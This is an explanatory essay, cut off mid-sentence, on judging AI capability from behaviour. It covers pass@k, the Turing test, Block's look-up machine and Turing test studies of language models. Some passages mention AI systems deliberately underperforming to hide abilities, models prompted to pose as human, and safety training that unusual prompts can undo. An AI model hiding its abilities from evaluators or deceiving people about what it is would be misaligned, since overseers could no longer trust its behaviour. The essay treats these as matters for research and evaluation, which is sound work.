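# Judging how capable AI is from its behaviour, and why it may be more capable than it appears

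## What does it mean to say that an AI system can do something?

An AI system is capable of a task if it would reliably succeed at it under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. People mostly judge capability from behaviour, such as a chatbot's answers, scores on standard tests, and mistakes that circulate online. Behaviour is imperfect evidence of capability, because a system may fail at a task it would manage under other conditions, or answer a question correctly without the ability the question was meant to test.

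Most arguments about what AI systems can do concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These arguments are easier to follow if you know what such a model produces and how.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A small program, the tokenizer, cuts the user's text (the prompt) into a list of tokens. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes this list and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score z has probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary, where T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. The software then usually draws one token at random according to these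 probabilities, adds it to the list and runs the function again, until the answer is complete.

A model has a probability for each possible answer to a question rather than a single answer, and the user sees one random draw. The same prompt can therefore yield a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later.

The function gets its behaviour from training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, which begins with pretraining. Developers run trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next receives a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not necessarily help anyone. Given a customer's complaint, it may well produce a second complaint, because complaints often appear together on web pages.

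Developers train the base model further to turn it into an assistant. They first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs judged good. People or another model compare answers to judge style and manners. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result and return +1 or −1. According to van Duijn and colleagues, it is an open question how much of this training adds new ability and how much only makes accessible the abilities the model already gained in pretraining.

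Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a harness, which is software that writes the prompts, passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. The same model can therefore answer questions in a chat window with one attempt at each, or work in a harness with tools, notes and a hundred attempts.

So a claim about what "the AI" can do must specify which system it is about. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count only the core function as the model. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling, the prompt and the harness as background conditions, like the lighting when somebody inspects a vase. They admit that this boundary is a convention, but it is a useful one. If a filter blocks all hate speech before it reaches the user, the model can still produce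 hate speech, even though the model and filter together cannot deliver it.

### Scores, competence and performance

Researchers usually measure ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real problem reports from software projects. The model has to edit the project's code to fix the problem, and the fix counts as working if it passes the project's own tests. Benchmarks let researchers compare scores across models without inventing a new test for each one.

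Harding and Sharadin nevertheless refuse to define capability by benchmarks. Most abilities have no benchmark. Some, such as writing beautiful poetry or making a new mathematical discovery, may never get a good one, because the people who build a benchmark must decide in advance what counts as success. A benchmark score also covers only one set of questions under one set of conditions, and the tasks that users later bring can be different.

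Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in 1965 to separate a speaker's knowledge of a language from the speaker's actual utterances. The psychologist Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected this distinction. There are four possible combinations, since a system may have an ability or lack it, and may succeed or fail in either case.

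*Ability with success* is the ordinary case. For example, a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, and 58 when asked for 24 + 34.

*Ability with failure* is common in people. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", although they know the past tense of "swim". Firestone also points to infants, who drop their favourite toys as if they did not know the toys would fall. Yet in psychologists' puppet shows, infants stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They expect unsupported objects to fall but lack the motor control to keep hold of their toys. Language models' well-known miscounting of the letters in "strawberry" may be another example. The model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) therefore likens the error to a limit of perception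 rather than of thought.

*Success without ability* is the reverse. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen these vases before and remembers their labels. He couldn't do the same with new vases. Similarly, a model that has memorised the test questions can answer them correctly without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

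*Neither ability nor success* describes an English speaker who knows no Mandarin and hears a sentence in it. It can be hard to establish that a failure is due to a missing ability. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since he failed even when he did not have to speak, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that the ability is missing.

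An observer sees only whether the system succeeded or failed. Each result is compatible with two of the four cases, so the observer needs more than the result to tell which case it is.

### When a model "tries"

A natural first definition is that a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it does the task reliably. Harding and Sharadin believe that most practitioners work with something like this. Under this definition, a model that fails a task may still be able to do it, since it may succeed reliably under better conditions, and a single lucky success isn't enough to show ability. But the definition doesn't exclude Kevin, who is perfectly reliable on the vases he remembers. It also has the absurd result that a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question can add 23 and 34, because it will give the right answer every time.

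Their remedy comes from a long tradition in the philosophy of human action, which holds that a person is able to do something if they would do it were they to try. Applied to models, this means roughly that a model has a capability if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the relevant range of tasks *whenever its output is an attempt at the task*.

A model need not have a will for this to make sense, because Harding and Sharadin put an explanation in the place of trying. An output counts as an attempt at addition if "it is adding" explains the output better than any rival description does, such as "it is repeating a number from the prompt". They propose a test that uses small changes to the input:

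- Change something that matters to the task. If 23 becomes 24, the output should change.
- Change something that does not matter. If "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", the output should stay the same.

The model instructed to output 57 fails the first part because its answer stays at 57 when the numbers change. Testing Kevin on vases he has never seen exposes his trick in a similar way. An evaluator who follows the analysis runs many tasks under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that were not attempts, and checks how reliably the rest succeed.

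Developers train assistants to refuse to write hate speech, but unusual prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. On the conditional analysis, the earlier training made the model try less often but didn't change what happens when it tries, so the model is still capable of writing hate speech.

The second part of the test is hard to apply to translation, because almost any change to the sentence matters. It is also unclear how much one must reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping.

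The analysis has a deeper problem with models that never try. Suppose training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt could draw out an attempt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case the analysis implies that it still has the ability. Most people would say that training had removed it. Philosophers have long known of the same problem with human abilities. Harding and Sharadin are not sure that "it would succeed if it tried" has a definite truth value here. In case the analysis does need repair, they suggest adding the condition that some action leading to success must be practically available to the model, which depends on how probable the corresponding outputs are. This is reasonable, but it makes ability a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how probable the outputs must be.

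### One model, two scores

The same gap sits in the word "reliably", which carries no number. Take a model that solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts. Researchers report such results in two ways. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, here 5%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is the chance per attempt and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

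pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds on 5% of single attempts, twenty attempts all fail with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so its pass@20 is about 64%. By the same formula, the same model's pass@100 is about 99%, because only the number of attempts has changed.

A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task as passed only if *all* k attempts succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares the two because they measure different things. Adding a second, much better model to the comparison shows how much the measures differ.

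| Chance per attempt | Attempts | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 20 | 64% | practically 0% |
| 5% | 100 | 99% | practically 0% |
| 95% | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 20 | practically 100% | 36% |
| 95% | 100 | practically 100% | 0.6% |

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers collect n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success. They then average this share over the problems in the benchmark, which hides how the chance of success varies between problems. A model with an average pass@1 of 5% may have a 5% chance on every problem, in which case a hundred attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. It may also always solve five problems in a hundred and never solve the others. More attempts would then add nothing because,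 as *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, they cannot help where the chance of success is zero. Real cases lie in between. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of expert-level science, *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) found that five attempts by one model all gave the same letter 88% of the time. Perfect selection among the five would have added only three points.

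Whether 5% or 99% better describes what the 5% model can do depends on whether someone can recognise a correct attempt. If the task is a formal proof, a proof checker can test all hundred attempts, and the user gets a correct proof 99% of the time. If nobody can check the answer, the user has a hundred answers, about five of them right, and no way to tell which. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help if one wrong answer appears in 10% of attempts, because it will tend to outnumber the right one, and more attempts make this more likely.

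Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the difference between producing a correct answer and selecting it, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of that year, on mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the answer was selected by majority voting or a scoring model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap persists in more recent work. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that at least one of sixteen attempts was correct for 68.93% of problems, while the selected answer was correct for 37.99%.

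A high pass@k can overstate a model's ability, even with a perfect answer key. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that picks every token at random. Given enough attempts it would write anything, but they would credit it with almost no abilities. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows if the model has any chance of solving each problem. Lucky guesses may partly explain a result from Brown and colleagues, in which a tiny model, Pythia-160M, solved 0.27% of the mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The scoring checked only the final answer, so a correct guess counted as a solution. Guessing is much less likely to produce a working program, and models of the same family solved no programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts, although Brown and colleagues suspect this was because the training data contained too little code.

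Luck does not explain every correct answer, however. The same researchers read 105 chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) from the Llama model's correct answers to school-level word problems, and found that over 90% were sound. On the geometry problems, though, a critic model rejected most of the solutions it examined, even though their final answers were correct. To tell whether a rare success reflects ability, we therefore have to check how the model reached its answer on each task.

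One response is to set a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the chance of success exceeds a fixed level, to exclude lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* instead reports the share of tasks that a model solves at each level of reliability. With a threshold of 50%, the 5% model cannot do the problem. That standard is useful to someone who asks once and acts on the reply, and *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) notes that many deployed systems give a single response. It would be a poor guide for a mathematics group with a proof checker and the budget for a hundred attempts.

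No single threshold of reliability fits every use, and Harding and Sharadin accept that the threshold depends on the capability. Someone using a model to write code for breaking into a computer quickly finds out whether an attempt has worked, so a 5% chance of success per attempt may be enough. A model that is right 5% of the time would not count as able to advise a patient who asks once about a dose of medicine and cannot check the reply.

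## Can behaviour alone show that a machine is intelligent?

An observer can rarely tell from a single answer whether a system has an ability. A long conversation on topics the observer chooses might reveal more, because memorised answers and lucky guesses should eventually run out. The mathematician Alan Turing based a test on such conversations in 1950. Philosophers still disagree about whether any amount of good conversation could show that a machine is intelligent, which here means able to think or reason at all rather than unusually clever.

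### The imitation game

Turing opened his paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", with the question "Can machines think?" and then replaced it with a question about a game. He argued that if the answer to the first question depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. He preferred the question about the game because he could state it in fairly unambiguous words.

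The game has three players, who communicate only by text. A man tries to convince an interrogator that he is a woman, while a woman tries to help the interrogator tell which of them is the woman. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) interpret this to mean that the machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they identify the man in the original game.

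Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the standard for passing. The organisers of a 2014 competition nevertheless relied on it when they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more tolerant of its mistakes.

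Turing saw that the game put machines at a disadvantage, because a computer could give itself away by being fast and accurate at arithmetic. A person pretending to be a computer would likewise fail at once, because people are slow and inaccurate at it. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer comes after about thirty seconds and is 105621, which is 100 too low.

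To pass Turing's imitation game, a machine must hide some of what it can do. A machine might also think in a way so unlike a person's that it could never pass. Turing therefore offered success in the game as sufficient, but not necessary, for crediting a machine with thought.

### Block's look-up machine

The best-known argument against the test comes from the philosopher Ned Block, whose 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that would pass without any intelligence. Block first makes the test as strong as he can. Human judges weaken it because they may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style, or accept a mindless one such as ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA looks for keywords and returns stock phrases. If the user types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may return a question about what else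 comes to mind when the user thinks of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that somebody has defined what counts as a sensible reply.

He then distinguishes a disposition from a capacity. A system's dispositions are facts of the form "if it receives input *i*, it produces output *o*". A capacity adds a condition about the system's internal state: if it is in state *s* and receives input *i*, it produces output *o*. A paralysed person isn't disposed to answer questions but still has the capacity, because they would answer if their muscles worked. Somebody who could answer but doesn't want to also has the capacity without the disposition. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability has a similar structure, since they hold that a model can do something if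 it would succeed if it tried.

With both repairs, the view that behaviour is enough defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything a person might type. Block argues against this definition.

1. If the claim is true, any machine with this capacity is intelligent.
2. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many of them in an hour. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore finite.
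3. Given enough time and money, a team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
4. A simple machine could use the list to converse. When the user types sentence A, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the user replies with C, it picks one that begins with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence, and so on.
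5. This machine has the capacity to respond sensibly for an hour, but it has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity is therefore not sufficient for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Premise 5 is the one that needs defending, and Block does so by arguing that the user is seeing the programmers' intelligence, not the machine's. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to somebody who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the copyist can play chess.

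Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though its programmers built those methods into it. He also does not require a machine to work like a human brain. He imagines Martians who behave as people do but whose minds work very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument excludes only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply.

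Block's machine resembles Kevin, the man who sorted Ming vases from forgeries by remembering their labels. Testing Kevin on new vases would show that he had only memorised the labels, but the machine has a stored reply to every sentence. Its answer changes if the user changes a number in a sum, and stays the same if the user only rewords the question, so small changes to the input would not reveal that it is looking up its answers.

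### Hiding intelligence and faking it

Before he introduces the machine, Block contrasts intelligence with pain. A stoic could feel pain and never show it, and an actor could show all the signs of pain without feeling any. An intelligent machine might likewise hide its intelligence if, for example, its programmers had made it believe that acting intelligently was against its interest. But Block finds it hard to see how an unintelligent system could fake intelligence perfectly, since faking it that well would apparently require intelligence.

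An observer can learn more from a system's success than from its failure. A system can hide an ability by withholding good answers, so people who test AI worry about deliberate underperformance. But it can fake an ability indefinitely only by continuing to give good answers to questions that someone else chooses.

Block presents his look-up machine as an exception, because it is unintelligent but perfectly imitates an intelligent system. If such machines could be built, even an hour of excellent conversation might come from one. But the machine would have to store an enormous number of conversations. On one estimate Block considers, there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and about a hundred of them fit into an hour. This gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his argument needs only a logically possible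 machine, because the view he attacks is about what intelligence *is*. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the whole list of conversations could fit into a space the size of a head.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is logically possible and calculates how long it could keep up a conversation in the actual universe. Each additional bit of information in the conversation doubles the number of conversations the machine must have stored. A machine that can store S bits can therefore handle only about log₂ S bits of conversation. Shieber assumes that English carries about five bits per word and that people speak 200 words a minute, which comes to 16.7 bits a second. So

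longest test in seconds ≈ log₂(S) / 16.7.

Shieber estimates S by assuming that the whole observable universe stores one bit in every volume of the smallest size that physics allows, then rounds up generously to 10^200 bits. The machine would run out of storage after about 140 words, or less than a minute. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the machine would still last only about 800 words, or four minutes. Infinitely divisible matter would not help, because current physics limits the information in a region however finely its matter can be divided.

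A store as large as the universe would also be useless in conversation, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) includes the time it takes to reach the stored replies, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds of conversation. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could sustain less than six seconds.

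A real test covers only a small sample of the possible conversations, so a system might also pass by luck. Shieber compares such a test to throwing darts at random at a board to find out how much of it is red. If a system would respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it does so in more than 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones is less than about 1 in 500. For more than 750 of 1,000, the probability is about 1 in 10^27. These figures show that luck quickly becomes an implausible explanation as the number of conversations grows, but they don't carry over directly to actual tests, because human interrogators don't choose their questions at random from everything anyone could type.

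Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have proved that anything that passes is intelligent. Some other unintelligent mechanism might need much less storage. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He thinks it might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention in a long test. The asymmetry is therefore weak in short or undemanding conversations, where faking is easy, but strong when the interrogator can ask about anything and keeps probing.

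In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but he argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. Block had considered whether the machine's failure to discuss events after the programmers finished its list might reveal what it is. He replied that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss recent news either, and that the programmers could imitate a castaway. This is a good reply about news, but it is less convincing about facts outside the text, such as how long the user has just paused, because the list contains only sentences. Block's general answer is that programmers could in principle list every other kind of input too, but this would make an already impossible list even longer.

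### The Chinese room

In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding the questions or the answers. Since the person does everything a computer would do, Searle concludes that running any program is not enough for understanding.

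The systems reply is that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head, and would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders can respond that the memorised program would be a second system in the same head, which understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. The two sides start from different intuitions about whether manipulating symbols could ever amount to understanding, and no conversation with the room could settle the disagreement.

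In Shieber's comparison, critics of the Turing test treat intelligence like a cold, while defenders treat it like fluency in Italian. Peter may cough and stay in bed without having a cold, because an illness has a hidden cause. But if Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say that he is only faking fluency. Whichever side is right about thought, capability in the sense of reliable success is much more like fluency, so the Chinese room is capable of answering questions in Chinese whether or not anything in it understands them.

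### Language models in the imitation game

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran Turing's game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. An interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games. If interrogators cannot tell the two apart, they should choose the AI as the human about half the time.

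Jones and Bergen mainly tested two large language models, GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were doing more than guessing, and an older model, GPT-4o, as a second baseline. All the language models received a basic prompt explaining that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also included the rules and some recent news. In some games, Jones and Bergen also told GPT-4.5 and Llama to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

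| AI system | Chosen as the human, all games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. With only the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

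Someone who saw only the games with the basic prompt might have concluded that GPT-4.5 could not pass for a human, but it could when given a few more sentences of instruction. The basic prompt did expose a real weakness, however. The models could appear humanlike, but in UC San Diego's news release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that they were less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen had also tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and chosen the best combinations, so people helped find a convincing character.

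The game probably did not measure intelligence in Turing's sense. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo or an informal phrase. Verdicts were unusually accurate when interrogators judged a witness human because the witness did not know something. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

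Jones and Bergen deny that superficial tricks explain the whole result, since a model has to seem more human than the real person beside it in at least half the games. This is a fair point, but the comparison was slightly uneven. They told GPT-4.5, but not the human witnesses, to play an introverted 19-year-old, and they acknowledge that people might have matched the model if given the same instruction.

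Five minutes is also short. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and 36 of 37 interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, after an average of about 14 minutes. In the version with a man imitating a woman, only 16 of 37 interrogators identified the man, so the model clearly failed by Turing's own comparison. The extra time may not explain this result, because the prompt also asked for formal language, while Jones and Bergen's persona used slang.

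Jones and Bergen later repeated their experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Even with three times as long, ordinary interrogators could not reliably tell GPT-5 or Llama from the human. Jones and Bergen leave open whether experts, people with practice, or interrogators with several hours could do so.

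Wellyanto and colleagues tried a harder version, in which a model imitated one of the researchers using ten years of that person's private messages. The interrogators, who were the researcher's friends and colleagues, preferred the model to a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real person to the model in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

A model's writing may differ from a human's even when people cannot tell them apart. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software judges on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The human interrogators had been right in 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of AI text, in 89%. The persona reduced the human judges' accuracy from 69%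 to 40% and Claude's from 96% to 59%, but made little difference to GPTZero's. The best software judges were newer than the models they judged and may have seen similar text in training. Still, their success means that GPT-4.5 and Llama had passed because people missed detectable differences between the models' writing and human writing.

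## Does failing a test show that an AI lacks the ability?

The writer Gwern Branwen proposed in 2020 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." At the time, people were trying out GPT-3, a large base model from OpenAI, and publishing its mistakes. His maxim echoes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing a program can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

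In one widely shared example, the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes his foot had, and it wrongly answered two. When every earlier question in its prompt has received a straight answer, a base model is likely to continue with another. Other users gave GPT-3 a prompt in which nonsense questions received the reply "yo be real", and it began to reject nonsense.

The argument behind the maxim runs as follows.

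1. If a model gives right answers much more often than chance would allow, it has the knowledge in some form.
2. A wrong answer shows only that one prompt, with one set of settings and one random draw, failed to bring the knowledge out.
3. Some other prompt or setting might bring it out, and nobody can try them all.
4. Right answers can therefore prove that a model has the knowledge, but wrong answers cannot prove that it lacks it.

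We can rely on Premise 1 only if the tester has ruled out simpler explanations. A model that answers every sum with a random small number will sometimes say that six plus eight is fourteen. The computer scientist Ernest Davis found a similar problem with the "yo be real" repair. When he tested GPT-3 with an extended version of the prompt, it sometimes replied "yo be real" to meaningful questions and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. Some of its success on nonsense questions may therefore have come from a general tendency to reject questions.

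Premise 2 is correct, and it also applies to repeated failures under the same conditions. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most probable token. If GPT-3 gets a question wrong at this setting, it gives the same wrong answer every time, even if sampling several answers and ranking them would almost always find the right one. A comment in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that some published failures came from this setting.

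Premise 3 is also true, but it applies to any general claim. Doctors cannot give a drug to every possible patient, yet they still conclude that some drugs do not work. Failed tests therefore cannot strictly prove that an AI lacks an ability, but they can still be evidence that it does, and most disputes about AI are about evidence.

Critics of AI often treat a model's failure at a task as evidence that it lacks an ability. *Deflating Deflationism* reconstructs their reasoning as follows: a model with an ability should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is enough, so if it fails at one of them, we should be less confident that it has the ability. The weak point is the assumption that the ability is enough for the task the model failed. A test of arithmetic, for example, also requires the model to read the question, follow the instructions and write the answer in the expected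 form.

### Other causes of failure

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) describe two ways people judge models unfairly by human standards. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to overlook incidental causes of failure. They group these causes into three types.

*Task demands* are requirements of a test that have little to do with the ability being tested. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. The researcher can ask it whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is grammatical, but to answer, the model also needs to know what "grammatical" means and how to answer questions about sentences. A less demanding test compares the probabilities the model gives to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A small model may give "are" the higher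 probability even if it answers the question incorrectly.

*Computational limits* matter because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to give the product of two four-digit numbers immediately, it must do the whole multiplication within that amount, but it has much more computation available when it can write out the intermediate steps. Similarly, some people can multiply such numbers on paper but not in their head.

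*Interference inside the model* occurs when one process blocks the output of another. Neel Nanda and colleagues found a clear case in 2023. They trained a small network to add numbers on a scale that returns to zero at a fixed number, like a clock. The network first memorised the sums in its training data. It then gradually developed a general method, but for a while it still failed on new sums because the memorised answers interfered. When the researchers isolated the general method, its performance on new sums began to improve before the intact network's did.

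The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's successful strategy because people would do the task differently. Nanda's network, for example, represents numbers as positions on circles and uses trigonometry to add them by combining rotations. Hardly anyone adds like this, but the method works for sums that weren't in the network's training data, so it would be odd to deny that the network can add. Block made the same point with his Martians. An unfamiliar strategy is still a good reason to test a model on new cases, since it may be a shortcut that works only on the original test.

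*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) lists five human-centred assumptions that may hold back research on language models, including the use of benchmarks originally made for people.

### Lessons from research on animals

Psychologists who study animals have argued about unfair comparisons for more than a century. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's Canon, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. The rule guards against anthropomorphism, which is reading human thoughts into other creatures. In the 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal named the opposite mistake "anthropodenial", refusing in advance to accept that animals might share human traits. Perretologia's *Anthropomorphism and Anthropodenial in Our Understanding of Animals* traces both mistakes to using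 people as the reference point.

Elephants show how a poor test can hide an ability. In early studies they failed to recognise themselves in mirrors, but the mirrors were small and stood outside the enclosure. In 2006 de Waal, Joshua Plotnik and Diana Reiss put an elephant-sized mirror inside the enclosure at the Bronx Zoo. One of the three elephants, Happy, repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the mirror.

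De Waal's point about mirrors applies fully to machines, because a fair test has to suit whatever is taking it. He also argued that if closely related species behave alike, the simplest explanation is that they inherited the same mental processes. Language models share no common ancestor with people, so similar behaviour is weaker evidence of a similar process in their case.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that researchers often compare animals and machines with an idealised human, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". *Deflating Deflationism* gives an example. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Early and small language models often made the same mistake. Nobody concludes from this error that people do not know the story or cannot reason about it, so the error alone should not lead us to conclude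 that about a model.

People may also receive help that models don't. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, examined earlier work on nested sentences, in which one clause sits inside another. Language models had done worse than people on the hardest of these sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave a language model a short prompt with a few examples, still much less help than the people had received, it did better than they had. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at the start. The earlier comparison had therefore partly measured the effect of training.

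### How much a failure should change our minds

Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it lacks it. If it has the ability, it still has a 40% chance of failing our test because of obstacles like those above. If it lacks the ability, it has a 98% chance of failing, and otherwise succeeds by luck. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has the ability after one failure is

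(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 29%.

One success would have raised the probability from 50% to about 97%. This agrees with Gwern's maxim, since the success changes our belief much more than the failure. But the difference depends on how hard it is to succeed by luck. On a yes-or-no question, a model without the ability has a 50% chance of being right by guessing. A success then raises the probability only to 55%, and a failure lowers it only to 44%, so neither is strong evidence.

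Several failures can be much stronger evidence than one. If the attempts differ enough for their results to be independent, each failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41, so the probability that it has the ability falls to 14% after two failures, 6% after three and 1% after five.

The probability that the model has the ability falls much less if the attempts share a flaw. Suppose there is a 30% chance that our prompt has a defect that would make even a capable model fail every time. If the prompt is sound, a capable model fails one attempt in seven, so its overall chance of failing a single attempt is again 40%. The first failure still lowers the probability to 29%, but after either two or five failures it is about 25%. By then, if the model does have the ability, the prompt is probably defective. We cannot find out by running the same prompt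 again, so a hundred people posting the same failed question add little evidence beyond what the first person provided.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an unusually careful study of failures by reasoning models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers tested them on puzzles because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules and use a program to check every move.

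- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
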